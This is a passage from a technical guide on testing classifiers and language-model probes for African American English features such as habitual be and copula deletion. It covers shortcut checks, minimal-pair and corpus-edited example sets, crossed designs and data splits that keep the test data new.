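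|---|---|---|
| Multiple negation, no examples | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Multiple negation, with examples | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Habitual be, no examples | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Habitual be, with examples | 0.96 | <0.001 |

A coefficient of 0.96 means that, for sentences with the same correct label, informality multiplied the odds of the answer "present" by about 2.6. The examples in the prompt seem to have introduced the effect, perhaps because the model copied their style along with their grammar. The contrast for multiple negation is weaker than it looks, because that test had only 198 sentences (the column headings of the paper's data table appear to be swapped) and the model made only about ten mistakes on them without examples, too few for the regression to show much. The habitual be result comes from one of ten subsets of the data, and many of its positive sentences were synthetic, which made informality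 harder to judge.

Porwal and colleagues also tested whether answers depended on the previous answers in the same batch, and reported strong effects. But their variable was the share of the last five answers that matched the current one, which builds in a correlation. If a model labels nine out of ten sentences "absent", an "absent" answer will match most of the answers before it and a "present" answer will match few, even if the order has no influence. Consistent with this, LLaMA, which without examples labeled about 9% of the habitual be sentences "present", had the most extreme coefficient. Asking about each sentence separately prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones.

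Newer models still produce false positives, but reasoning reduces them. With the researchers' prompt, the 2025 models that De Timmerman and colleagues tested found 92% to 99% of the segments with a feature, averaged over five features, but precision was only 0.49 to 0.74. On habitual be, Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes with reasoning. Without reasoning, it still found every case, but its precision was 0.75. GPT-4.1 mini also found every case, with a precision of 0.50.

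The mistakes resemble the earlier ones. The models quoted "we was" and "it was four of us" as copula deletion, although both contain a form of "to be". Even with reasoning, Gemini had a precision of 0.60 on copula deletion, with 20 false alarms among the 70 segments that lacked it. When the researchers told the models that they were over-predicting and had them write their own instructions, precision rose by 8 to 11 points. Some of the problem is therefore that the models label features as present too readily, rather than that they can't distinguish them.

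### Dialect and noise

A classifier may also respond to unusual text in general, rather than to non-standard grammar specifically. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, trained a logistic regression to distinguish AAE versions of reasoning problems from Mainstream American English versions, using the activations of nine language models at the point where they give the answer. Accuracy was 99% or higher for every model. This doesn't prove that the models represent AAE, because the classifier could have used any consistent difference between the two versions.

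Another of Elle's experiments shows why this matters. She converted Mainstream sentences into dialects, other languages, and noisy copies with swapped, dropped, inserted or capitalised letters. She mean-pooled the activations at each layer and computed the cosine similarity between the original and the changed sentence, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Similarity followed much the same pattern for all the changes. It was low at the input, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the output.

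The curves differed in height. At the last layer, the dialect versions were closer to the originals than sentences altered in 10 of the 11 other ways. Two altered sentences can also be equally far from the original but in different directions, and a probe could then tell them apart perfectly. So the experiment doesn't show whether a dialect probe confuses dialect with noise, but it gives a good reason to check.

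Other measurements in the study also suggest that the models treated AAE much like noisy text. AAE versions raised the models' uncertainty about the next token by 0.29 nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information), against 0.22 for noisy text and −0.03 for translations. Elle also compared gradients, the adjustments a model would make to its weights if it trained on a text. Unrelated Mainstream texts had an average gradient similarity of 0.57. The similarity was 0.35 between a text and its AAE version, and 0.36 between a text and a copy with 15% of its letters dropped. However, accuracy on the problems fell by 3.1 points for AAE and by at most 1.2 for noise or translation.

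*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the shortcut more concrete. The researchers made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe on the last token's vector to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The probe also separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in three benchmarks of real linguistic contrasts, and did so better than the models' sentence probabilities. Probes on small random sets of neurons also worked to some extent, so the information is easy to find.

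The last token's vector thus carries a general signal that a sentence violates the norms of the training text, which is mostly standard English. Wang and colleagues did not test dialect, but if the signal also marks "Sue be singing" as wrong, a probe for habitual be could score well using that signal alone.

To check whether a probe is responding to oddness rather than the dialect feature, a researcher can damage sentences that lack the feature and count how many the trained probe labels "present". If the share is much higher than for the undamaged sentences, the probe responds to oddness. The damaged sentences should match the dialect sentences in number of changes and in how much they raise the model's surprisal, since a few swapped letters may be too mild or too strong a test. For copula deletion, the best damage is to remove some other small word, as in "She is teacher". Researchers can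 also add damaged sentences to the negative training examples, so that oddness no longer predicts the label. The probe that Wang and colleagues built suggests a baseline in which researchers train a probe only on random damage, test it on the dialect data, and see how much of the dialect probe's score it leaves unexplained.

Wang and colleagues also tested their probe on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility, and it did worse than the models' own probabilities. A dialect probe should likewise fail on contrasts unrelated to the feature, such as casual versus formal vocabulary.

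### Reading at the word or at the end

One way to exclude the rest of the sentence is to read the vector at the feature itself. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) compared positions in 25 models that process text from left to right. They used sentence pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", where one version becomes ungrammatical at a critical word ("like" or "likes"). They read the last layer's vector at that word, at the word before it, and at the final punctuation mark.

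They used a very simple probe, whose weights were the average vector of the grammatical sentences minus that of the ungrammatical ones. They counted a probe as successful if it beat copies trained on shuffled labels by a statistically reliable margin of at least five points.

Probes succeeded in all 25 models at the critical word and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word before the critical word, where the two versions are still equally grammatical. Probes at the end succeeded more often, but successful probes at the critical word were more accurate on average. Probes at the critical word were also more specific to the kind of violation they were trained on. Their advantage when tested on that kind rather than another averaged 14%, compared with 6.6% for probes at the end.

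The generality of the final position is a drawback when the question is whether a model has learned one particular dialect feature. A signal that transfers from verb agreement to quite different rules could also make habitual be, "we was" and a missing article look alike. Reading at "be" should give a more specific answer. This is an inference from standard grammar to dialect and needs testing, but position is easy to vary.

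Probing the word before the feature is a useful control. If a probe can already predict habitual "be" from the vector at "Sue" in "Sue be singing", it must be using the earlier context, such as the topic or the speaker's style. This control doesn't work in BERT, where the vector at "Sue" already reflects the "be" that follows. It also requires sentence pairs with the same beginning. In "She will be late", "will" is a legitimate grammatical clue that the "be" is not habitual, so success there wouldn't indicate a shortcut.

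Reading the vector at the critical word brings back the keyword problem. In "Sue be singing" and "Sue is singing", the vectors at that word will differ simply because the words differ. Li and Kim tried to remove such effects by subtracting the average vector for the same token. With these sentences, that would also erase the label, since every "be" is positive and every "is" is negative. Comparing habitual "be" with other uses of "be" solves this, but the sentences then begin differently. A dropped copula leaves no word to read, so the nearest substitute is the word that reveals the gap, such as "a" in "She a teacher".

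### Running the checks

The simplest check is to see how well a classifier can do using only words. A researcher searches for the obvious keyword, then trains a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs, using the same training and test sentences as the main classifier. If the main classifier does no better, its score is not evidence that it relies on anything beyond words. In *Learning from dialect classifiers*, Roemling ran such a regression alongside a neural model on Finnish, German, Greek and other varieties.

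Porwal and colleagues wrote a program that detects multiple negation by looking for a second negative word before the next conjunction or punctuation mark. It found every case in their data, with one false alarm and an F1 of 0.99, while GPT-4o mini's best weighted F1 was 0.95. The researchers wrote the rules after studying the annotated data, so the program may do worse on new text. But on these sentences, a classifier evidently needs to do little more than count negatives within roughly one clause to score well.

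Next comes an error analysis by co-occurring feature. This requires someone to label the other dialect features in the test sentences, at least the common ones. The invented classifier from earlier, with its respectable 75%, then comes apart:

| Test sentences | With habitual be | With other "be" | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AAE feature present | 60 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| No other AAE feature | 40 | 90 | 0% | 100% |

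Within each row, the classifier gives every sentence the same answer. A classifier that detected habitual *be* would have similar recall and specificity in both rows. Real results will fall between these two patterns, and estimates from small cells like the ten sentences here need wide error bars.

When there are too many features for a table, the researcher can use correlation with feature density instead. For a feature classifier, the researcher takes only the sentences without the feature and correlates the classifier's score with the number of other dialect features per word. The correlation should be near zero. By contrast, Demszky and colleagues wanted a high correlation, such as the 0.83 they found, because they were trying to measure the dialect as a whole.

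With a linear probe, one can also remove a suspected shortcut from the weights. Li and Kim did this for plausibility and similar properties. Let *θ* be the probe's weights and *φ* the difference between the average vectors for, say, informal and formal sentences. The new weights are

*θ*′ = *θ* − (*θ*·*φ* / *φ*·*φ*) *φ*,

which leaves the part of *θ* at right angles to *φ*. If *θ* = (3, 1) and *φ* = (1, 0), then *θ*′ = (0, 1). Li and Kim's probes worked about as well as before. When they instead removed the average direction of other grammaticality probes, performance collapsed, which shows that the method can take out a signal that matters. It removes only one direction, though, and informality may be spread over several.

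Word removal shows what a classifier relied on in a particular sentence. Xie, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Lexical Features from Dialects via Interpretable Dialect Classifiers*, describe the procedure for detectors that use the vector of the start marker:

1. Run the full sentence and record the probability of the predicted label.
2. Delete one word, run the shortened sentence and record the new probability.
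3. Subtract the new probability from the old one. The difference is the word's relevance.
4. Repeat for every word, then collect the most relevant words over the whole corpus.

Suppose a detector gives "My cousin don't call nobody because she be working" a probability of 0.90 for habitual be. Removing "be" lowers the probability to 0.85, while removing "nobody" lowers it to 0.40. These figures would show that the detector relied on the negation. Roemling also removes or masks parts of words, which suits features such as verb endings.

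Xie and colleagues then trained a second classifier to predict the first one's answers from only the most relevant words, to test how far those words could account for the decisions. Three words per sentence were enough to reproduce 93% of the decisions between Mainland and Taiwan Mandarin and 95% of those between Sicilian and Italian, in sentences that averaged 16 to 19 words. This result suited their goal of finding distinctive vocabulary, but in a detector meant to recognise a grammatical pattern, it could mean that the detector relies on a few individual words instead.

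Even distinctive words may reflect the corpus more than the dialect. The standard Italian sentences came from the European Parliament and the Sicilian ones from Wikipedia. An annotator judged that 37% of the words extracted for Italian belonged equally to Sicilian, as one would expect if some of them were parliamentary terms. The two kinds of Mandarin are written in different scripts, so a classifier can easily separate them without using differences in vocabulary.

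Deletion can mislead in other ways. When either of two cues is enough for the classification, removing one changes little, so both look irrelevant. Deletion also damages the sentence, which may itself change the probability. It can't test whether a classifier relies on dropped copulas or articles, because there is no word to delete. Taking "be" out of "she be working" leaves "she working", which is copula deletion, another feature of AAE. A general AAE detector that relied on "be" would hardly change its output, so this test couldn't distinguish it from a detector that ignored "be". Replacing "be" with "is" avoids damaging the sentence or introducing another AAE feature.

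## Writing positive and negative examples that isolate the feature

Researchers can remove many shortcuts before training by choosing examples in which the dialect feature varies but the usual cues stay the same. Such examples are also a better test of a classifier that someone else has trained. Both uses require a definition of the feature.

### What the label covers

Previlon and colleagues labelled every invariant "be" as habitual, including uses with a future meaning ("It be October 15th before we can move in") or an emphatic one ("New Haven be lit"). A perfect score on these labels therefore can't show that a classifier has learned the habitual meaning. A classifier that recognised only repeated events would be marked wrong for labelling the October sentence "absent".

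The annotation guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* is narrower, and annotators mark "be" only where it is an invariant auxiliary that indicates the recurrence of an event. APiCS's *African American English / Uses of the habitual marker* lists "Some of them be big and some of them be small" as an example of the marker, but this sentence generalises about a group and describes no recurring event. An annotator who followed the guide literally would label it 0, while Previlon and colleagues would count it as habitual. Either choice is defensible, but a classifier's score on one set of labels is weak evidence of how it would score on the other.

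Some sentences are unclear under any definition. Previlon and colleagues give "They used to say that she always be a spinster" as one example of a habitual pattern, but it could also be "she'd always be a spinster" with the "'d" lost in speech or transcription. Their annotators for that archive listened to the recordings, but a text classifier has only the words. Such sentences are best left out of a test set.

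For copula deletion, the labels should also distinguish sentences that keep the copula from sentences that have no copula to drop. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) uses three labels. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 1,832 instances with a copula, 880 with a dropped copula and 1,833 labeled "irrelevant". The classifier made one error on 300 test instances, mistaking a kept copula for a dropped one. The researchers then ran it on other parts of CORAAL and checked every utterance it selected. This check removes false positives but doesn't recover any dropped copulas the classifier missed.

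### Minimal pairs

Demszky and colleagues wrote roughly five minimal pairs for most features. In each pair, the sentence without the feature had to be one where the feature could have occurred, and it had to be acceptable in standard American and British English.

Each sentence also served as an example for all the other features. For instance, a sentence with a resumptive pronoun became a negative example for focus "only" after the researchers checked that it didn't also contain that feature. The 113 sentences therefore yielded about 113 labelled examples for each of the ten features Lange had annotated. The test data were always real conversation.

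The researchers then drew corpus examples with the same number of positives and negatives for each feature as the minimal pairs, and repeated the draw ten times. Detectors trained on the minimal pairs had an average ROC-AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.790 for those trained on the matched corpus examples (with a standard deviation of 0.029 across draws). The design that includes the feature's name in the input showed a similar gap, 0.783 compared with 0.722.

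The detectors learned more per example from the hand-written sentences. The pairing of positive and negative examples may be the reason, but these sentences are also short, typical of the feature and free of the false starts common in real conversation. Training detectors on the same positives, with each negative replaced by an unrelated sentence of the same length, would show how much the pairing contributes.

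Some of the minimal pairs also differ in more than the target feature. For the habitual progressive, one pair sets "anybody giving donation, we are giving receipt" against "if anybody gives a donation, we give a receipt". The second sentence changes the verbs, as intended, but it also adds "if" and two articles. A classifier could separate the two by their articles alone. In the five pairs for focus "only", none of the negatives contains the word "only", so a word search would score perfectly on them.

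The extra articles are one example of a general problem. A writer who turns a dialect sentence into standard English tends to remove every dialect feature in it. Across many such pairs, "present" comes to mean dialect and "absent" to mean standard English, so a classifier that has learned only to tell the two varieties apart labels every example correctly. The same problem affects habitual be. Previlon and colleagues translate "I be in my office by 7:30" as "I am usually in my office by 7:30", and a classifier could tell these apart by the adverb or by the agreement between "I" and "am".

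Demszky and colleagues partly avoided this by sharing sentences between features. Roughly half of the negatives taken from other pairs contain some other feature of Indian English, so a detector that labeled all Indian English "present" would fit the training data badly. Using the method for a single feature, with only its own five pairs, removes this protection.

### Negatives edited with the help of a corpus

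Masis and colleagues wanted negative examples quicker to produce than hand-written ones, and ones that broke the feature's grammar in more ways than a translation does. They used the following procedure for each feature.

1. Write five seed sentences that contain the feature.
2. Take every run of three tokens in a seed. In the corpus, find the most frequent runs of two, three or four tokens that differ from it by at most one token.
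3. Swap each of these into the seed, which typically gives 10 to 50 new sentences, some with the feature and some without.
4. Read the new sentences in random order, skip the unclear ones and label the others, stopping at two positives and three negatives.

The last step takes 30 to 60 seconds per seed. Each seed then has three positive and three negative examples, counting the seed itself, for a total of 30 training sentences per feature.

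One seed for copula deletion was "He on the five dollar". The edits kept as positives were "He on the last five" and "He on the five". The negatives were "He was on the dollar", "on the other five dollar" and "on the five dollar". A hand-written negative would have been "He is on the five dollar bill". The edited set includes negatives with neither a subject nor a verb, which resemble the fragments that the detectors for Indian English mistook for dropped copulas.

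The table compares the two kinds of negatives by the percentage of each detector's 100 highest-ranked CORAAL utterances that had the feature.

| Feature | Hand-written negatives | Corpus-guided edits |
|---|---|---|
| Missing plural "-s" ("four or five month") | 17 | 62 |
| Missing possessive "-'s" ("my grandmama house") | 30 | 71 |
| "Is" or "was" with a plural subject | 63 | 100 |
| Copula deletion | 89 | 100 |
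| Habitual be | 100 | 100 |
| Double object ("I got me my own car") | 50 | 30 |
| Average of all 17 features | 57.9 | 67.4 |

The first three features account for about three quarters of the net gain. For habitual be, CORAAL doesn't show which method is better, because each detector's top 100 results were all correct. The detectors differed on 1930s interviews with formerly enslaved people, where the edits raised the number of correct results in the top 100 from 78 to 99.

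In Indian English the edits helped much less. Average ROC-AUC was slightly lower than with hand-written negatives (84.9% against 86.8%), and copula omission stayed at 73.8%. Training on both sets together gave the best average, 88.8%.

The two training sets also differ in size, since each seed yields six sentences with the edits and only two with a hand-written negative. Masis and colleagues argue that more data can't be the whole explanation, because ROC-AUC on Indian English fell to 76.3% when they added random corpus utterances as negatives to the hand-written set. But this result doesn't settle the effect of size, because the additions may have introduced a shortcut. The positives were selected example sentences and most of the negatives were now raw conversation, so a detector could separate them by source.

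The detector learned from edited versions of sentences that the researchers had made up, and CORAAL supplied only the frequent word sequences. The files that Masis and colleagues released confirm this, and the public AAE detector was trained on the edited and hand-written sets combined. De Timmerman and colleagues later misdescribed the detector as "finetuned on CORAAL data" and treated its scores as in-domain results. Its average F1 of 0.73 on CORAAL interviews is better evidence than an in-domain score would be, because the detector recognised many of the features in real speech after training on only several hundred constructed sentences.

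### Crossing two properties

A crossed design shows which of two properties a classifier learns when both predict the label. It sorts sentences into four cells. Here the properties are habitual be and multiple negation:

| | Multiple negation | No multiple negation |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual be | They be working late because they don't want no trouble. | They be working late because they don't want any trouble. |
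| Other "be" | They might be working late because they don't want no trouble. | They might be working late because they don't want any trouble. |

The researcher trains the classifier on sentences that have both habitual *be* and multiple negation, labelled "present", and sentences that have neither, labelled "absent". A classifier can fit these labels by learning either feature. The test uses sentences that have only one of the two. A classifier that learned habitual *be* gets all of these right, while one that learned multiple negation gets them all wrong. One that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

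Log-odds measure how strongly the classifier follows each property. Suppose it gives "present" a probability of 0.9 in the top right cell and 0.6 in the bottom left. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are 2.2 and 0.4. The first favours habitual be and the second favours negation, so the average in favour of habitual be is (2.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.9. The subtraction cancels out a general tendency to answer "present".

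In 2026, experimenters used this design on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, with 37 properties of text such as language, tone and the presence of code. After training on Spanish code and English prose, for example, the classifier sorted Spanish prose and English code by language. The experimenters could assign each property a single strength and predict which of two properties a classifier would sort by from the difference between their strengths. On pairs not used to calculate the strengths, the predictions were right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% for probes.

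For probes, a property's strength depended mostly on how far it moved the average activations. A short calculation shows why. Let *u* be the difference that habitual be makes to the average vector and *v* the difference that multiple negation makes, and assume that the two simply add up. On the training diagonal, the class averages differ by *u* + *v*, and a simple probe uses that difference as its weights. A sentence with habitual be but no multiple negation lies at (*u* − *v*)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

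(*u* + *v*)·(*u* − *v*)/2 = (|*u*|² − |*v*|²)/2.

If *u* has length 1 and *v* has length 2, the score is −1.5 and the probe classifies the feature as absent, even though it is present. The probe's output depends more on whichever property shifts the activations further. This is a problem for mean-pooled probes, because a single "be" may shift the average activation much less than an informal style does.

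For habitual be, a third cell in the training data would contain AAE sentences with multiple negation and some other "be", labelled "absent". In the experiments, adding a third cell was enough to get the fourth one right in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the unwanted property was much stronger, so the fourth cell still needs testing.

None of the 37 properties was a dialect feature, and a language model wrote most of the passages. The experimenters also thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong. The design doesn't depend on their results. A researcher judging an existing detector can skip the training and compare the detector's answers across all four cells.

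### An example set for habitual be

In the slides for their paper, Masis and colleagues contrast the positive example "I be out at my bus stop every day" with three negatives that use "I'm", "I'll be" and "I would be" instead. This is a good starting point because two of the negatives contain "be" and all four sentences contain "every day", so neither cue alone identifies the positive example. But all the negatives are in mainstream English.

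A fuller set should include examples on which at least four shortcuts fail. A classifier could search for the word "be", accept any "be" without an auxiliary or "to" before it, respond to other AAE features, or respond to any mention of a habit. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) uses a rule similar to the second to collect AAE texts, accepting "He be eating" but not "Should he be eating?". The sentences below are constructed, and the last column lists the shortcuts that misclassify each one.

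| Sentence | Habitual be | Shortcuts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| They be working late because they don't want any trouble. | present | other AAE features |
| They be working late because they don't want no trouble. | present | none |
| They don't be working late. | present | no auxiliary; other AAE features |
| They might be working late because they don't want no trouble. | absent | word search; other AAE features |
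| They usually have to be at work by seven. | absent | word search; habit |
| Be at work by seven if you don't want no trouble. | absent | word search; no auxiliary; other AAE features |
| They usually work late because they don't want any trouble. | absent | habit |
| They stay working late because they don't want no trouble. | absent | other AAE features; habit |

The first sentence is a positive with no other AAE feature. A classifier that detects the feature in the second sentence but not in the first depends on the multiple negation. Sentences like the first take care to write. "She be telling people she eight", from APiCS, also has a dropped copula, which could be restored by writing "she's eight". "She don't be working out", from Previlon and colleagues, has "don't" where mainstream English requires "doesn't", so the table uses "they" instead of "she". A list such as ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic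 Patterns*, which illustrates AAE features with recordings, helps to catch other unintended features.

The examples include the negated sentence "They don't be working late" because the auxiliary rule would reject it. Previlon and colleagues found that "don't" before "be" signals habitual be, except in commands. The command in the table is the opposite case, a non-habitual "be" with no auxiliary. Commands like "Don't be telling people my business" are safer to avoid because they can also be about a habit.

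A classifier that only searches for the word "be" would mislabel the modal, infinitive and imperative sentences. Two of them also contain multiple negation, so a classifier can't reject them just because they look like mainstream English. A classifier that checks for "be" and a habit separately would still mislabel the infinitive sentence, which contains both but expresses the habit with "usually".

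The last two sentences express habits without "be". In the final one, the AAE marker "stay" marks the habit, as in "Sue stay travelling", which APiCS Online translates as "Sue travels frequently". If a probe answers "present" to both, it may have detected habitual meaning in general rather than habitual "be". That would be an interesting result about the model, but not the one the label describes. Showing that a classifier distinguishes the habitual meaning from the invariant form would also require sentences like the one about October 15th, labelled "absent".

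Each row needs its own score and many sentences with different subjects and verbs. If every row had the same number of sentences, the auxiliary rule would get 75% of the whole set right, but this average would not show that it gets every sentence wrong in two of the eight rows.

### When edited sentences are too artificial

Mechanical edits can produce sentences that nobody says. AAE speakers reject "That baptismal pool be behind the choir stands", but a program that replaces "is" with "be" would produce it. According to ORAAL, AAE speakers don't drop "am", so a program that turns "I am coming over" into "I coming over" has produced an error, not copula deletion. If such sentences are all labelled "present", a classifier can succeed by detecting errors instead of the feature.

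Masis and colleagues allowed ungrammatical sentences among both the positive and negative examples. This is tolerable in training data if the test uses real speech. It is a more serious problem in a test set, because whether the classifier labels "on the other five dollar" correctly doesn't clearly show how it would label something a person might say.

Edited sentences also can't represent AAE as a whole. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which inserting AAE features by rule harmed models' performance on reasoning problems considerably less than having people rewrite the problems in AAE. This isn't a flaw in minimal pairs, since a person rewriting a problem in AAE makes many changes at once and a minimal pair is supposed to isolate one.

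AAE speakers should therefore read the test sentences without seeing the labels and mark those they wouldn't expect to hear. If they reject a sentence, the researcher should remove both it and its partner to keep the cells matched. The researcher can then compare scores on the edited sentences with scores on real ones of the same type. Interviews contain many modal negatives, such as "Those barriers really may not be holding them back", and ORAAL includes a recorded positive, "they be bothering you while you try and do your work". If a detector gets 95% of the edited modal sentences right but only 70% of the real ones, the edited sentences are too easy, and the researcher should report the lower figure.

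## Splitting the data so that the test is new

A classifier can label a test sentence correctly because its training data contained almost the same sentence. Researchers usually assign each sentence in a corpus at random to the training set or the test set. In a corpus of interviews, this puts closely related sentences in both sets.

### How copies get past a random split

Santiago et al. cut CORAAL transcripts into strings of 102 characters, each centred on one "be". When two instances of "be" were close together, their strings overlapped. A random 70/30 split like theirs puts one string of such a pair in the training set and the other in the test set 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Much of the test string has then already appeared in training.

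Pauses have a similar effect, because CORAAL's transcribers start a new utterance at each one, so one sentence can become two utterances. In an example from *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, "They almost alike" is followed after a pause by "except you have to be in a line of some sort". A random split can put the first half in the training data and the second in the test data. Even utterances from different parts of an interview share a speaker, a topic and a transcriber. If a speaker who often uses habitual *be* talks mostly about basketball, basketball words will predict the label in both the training and test data.

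Constructed examples come in sets of similar sentences. Masis and colleagues, for instance, made "He on the last five" and "He on the five" from the same seed sentence. Splitting such sentences at random would test the classifier on variants of its training data, which could make its score too high. Masis and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on real speech. Splitting minimal pairs between the training and test data can also make a score too low, because a classifier that memorises will mislabel a test sentence if the most similar training sentence is its partner with the opposite label.

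Information about the test data can also leak through the researcher. Previlon and colleagues found their first grammatical patterns in a separate archive, so the test sentences did not influence them, but they wrote five later rules after analyzing errors on CORAAL. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into ten parts, or folds, and test on each in turn after training on the rest. Every sentence is therefore in the test data once, so a rule written to fix an error in one round may be tested in another round on the sentence that prompted it.

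### What to hold out

The remedy is to choose a unit, such as the speaker, and keep everything that shares it on one side of the split.

| Unit held out | Shortcut it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | a person's favourite phrases and other habits | small with many speakers, large if a few produce most of the positives |
| Interview | topic, names, interviewer, transcriber's spelling | slightly more than for speakers |
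| Word | memorised words and pairs, such as "be working" | common words take many examples with them |
| Sentence frame | a memorised pattern, such as pronoun + "be" + "-ing" | training lacks a whole construction |
| Region or corpus | local topics, period, a project's transcription rules | often 5% to 25% of the data |
| Dialect | the other features of the training dialect | all labelled data from one dialect |

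Some interviews have two speakers, and some speakers appear in several recordings, so the safest approach is to keep recordings that share a speaker in the same group. Santiago et al. ignored the breaks between speakers and between texts when they cut their strings, so some strings mix two speakers or two transcripts. To separate such data fully, a researcher has to divide the transcripts between training and test sets before cutting the strings.

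Holding out a word is impossible for a feature that consists of one word, such as "finna". For habitual be, a researcher can hold out some of the verbs that follow it, training on "be working" and testing on "be singing". For constructed sentences, the frame is the seed or template, and all its variants go in the same set, either training or test.

The dataset in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions* gives an idea of how much data is lost by holding out a region. It has 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers, selected from CORAAL's eight components. Holding out the Lower East Side removes 530 utterances, or 5%, but leaves only ten speakers to test on. Holding out the Washington interviews of 1968 and 1969 removes 2,390, or 24%. The regions also differ in when the interviews were recorded. The Detroit interviews date from 1966 and the Atlanta ones from 2017 and 2018, so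 training a classifier on one and testing it on the other changes both the city and the period. Washington has interviews from both periods, so a researcher can change the period and keep the city.

The study's copula classifier made only one error on its test set, but the researchers don't mention keeping the speakers in that set separate from those in the training data. The training labels came from Washington and Detroit, so a better measure of its accuracy on new speakers would be the share of its null-copula labels that the researchers had to correct by hand in the five other components.

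A test on another dialect is the hardest to interpret. A detector trained on dropped copulas in AAE could be tested on Indian English sentences such as "my parents from Gujarat", where it can't use "ain't" or habitual be as cues. But the two dialects may drop the copula under different conditions, so a low score could mean either that the detector relied on a shortcut or that it learned the AAE rule correctly.

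### Splits made harder on purpose

Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed extrapolation splits, in which a probe trains on easier examples and is tested on harder ones. For habitual "be", the training data might contain only sentences with a pronoun directly before "be" and an "-ing" verb directly after it. The test data would contain negated sentences, such as "They don't be working late", or sentences with several words between the subject and "be".

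Recent results from other fields show how much the choice of split can matter. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on activations from seven models to predict how well language learners write, using 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages. They first tested the probes on a random fifth of the texts, then held out each corpus in turn and tested on that. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalises large errors more than small ones. The baseline used only essay length, sentence length and word length.

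| Test | Average probe | Baseline | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| Whole corpus held out | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

The probes lost about a third of their score and 70% of their lead over the baseline. The smaller lead is better evidence of shortcuts than the lower score, because the baseline also declined, which suggests that the held-out corpora were harder for any method. Five of the seven languages had only one corpus, so holding it out also removed the language from the training data. The corpora also differed in their raters and mix of proficiency levels. The experiment therefore doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

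The harder split also changed the ranking of the models. With each probe at its best layer, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.712 on the random split, ahead of the much smaller E5-Large at 0.649. On held-out corpora, E5-Large led with 0.481 to Qwen3-8B's 0.453.

Ordinary cross-validation also makes accuracy look more stable than it is on new data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B with 29 data sets. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across the folds of five-fold cross-validation, but 0.25 to 0.30 when the test was a whole data set left out of training. Part of this spread may come from the data sets themselves, since only seven contained both classes. On a set with only positives, accuracy equals recall, which can swing widely if the probe's scores shift relative to the threshold. Accuracy could swing in the same way on a region where nobody uses the dialect feature,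 since that region can only test specificity. Accuracy can also fall sharply on a new data set, as in *False Sense of Security* (2025), where a probe for harmful requests went from 99.6% on data like its training data to 29.5% on another collection.

### The synthetic habitual be sentences

A split can also fail because of what researchers add to the data. Habitual be is rare, so Santiago et al. made extra positive examples with a program that replaced or inserted words in real sentences containing it. The program used a thesaurus or a list of words with similar vectors. "We be having so much fun" became "we be have got so much fun", and "about it" became "astir it". The researchers kept the ungrammatical results because they thought the variety made the classifiers more robust.

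The program altered only positive sentences, so a word such as "astir" or "hither" is strong evidence for the label "present". A classifier can therefore learn to detect the program's edits instead of the grammar.

Santiago et al. split the data before adding synthetic sentences and put none in the test set, so recognizing synthetic text could not have raised the score. They also kept the natural proportion of habitual be, about one in ten, in the test set. Their ensemble's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.65, but some of that gain could have come from changes other than the new sentences. The researchers also filtered out many non-habitual sentences by rule, and training on balanced data makes a classifier answer "present" more often, which can raise F1 on a rare class even if the classifier ranks the sentences no better.

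Previlon and colleagues used the same method and got a larger improvement. Their plain Transformer, which received only words and word pairs, almost never found habitual be without augmentation. With augmentation, it reached a habitual F1 of 0.92. They write that the splits were identical in all experiments, which would mean a test set of 52 habitual and 402 other sentences.

The published scores don't fit that test set. With 52 positives, an F1 of 0.92 allows at most about nine errors. Even if all nine were false alarms, F1 on the other 402 sentences would be 0.99 and weighted F1 would be 0.98, but the reported weighted F1 is 0.93. In all twelve runs with synthetic data, weighted F1 is within 0.02 of habitual F1, as one would expect if the two classes were about the same size. Averaging over ten folds could produce this mismatch only if some folds failed almost completely, which is unlikely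 to have happened in all twelve runs.

Porwal and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier paper, used a Transformer based on that work as their baseline. They report adding about 3,500 synthetic sentences and dividing the data into ten balanced folds of 774, each with 373 habitual and 401 other sentences. That makes 3,730 habitual sentences in total. Previlon and colleagues had 517 natural ones, so at least 3,200 must be synthetic, or about 321 per fold. The fold in which Porwal and colleagues judged informality contained such sentences, which confirms that synthetic text entered their test folds. The scores in the 2024 paper suggest the same happened there, contrary to its description of the splits. Both groups released their data and code, which should allow a direct check.

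Testing on such a fold can fail to reveal that a detector has learned nothing about habitual be. For example, the detector could label every synthetic sentence "present" and every natural sentence "absent".

| | Fold with synthetic sentences | Natural test set |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual sentences | 373 (321 synthetic) | 52 |
| Other sentences | 401 | 402 |
| Habitual sentences found | 321 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.86 | 0 |
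| Habitual F1 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

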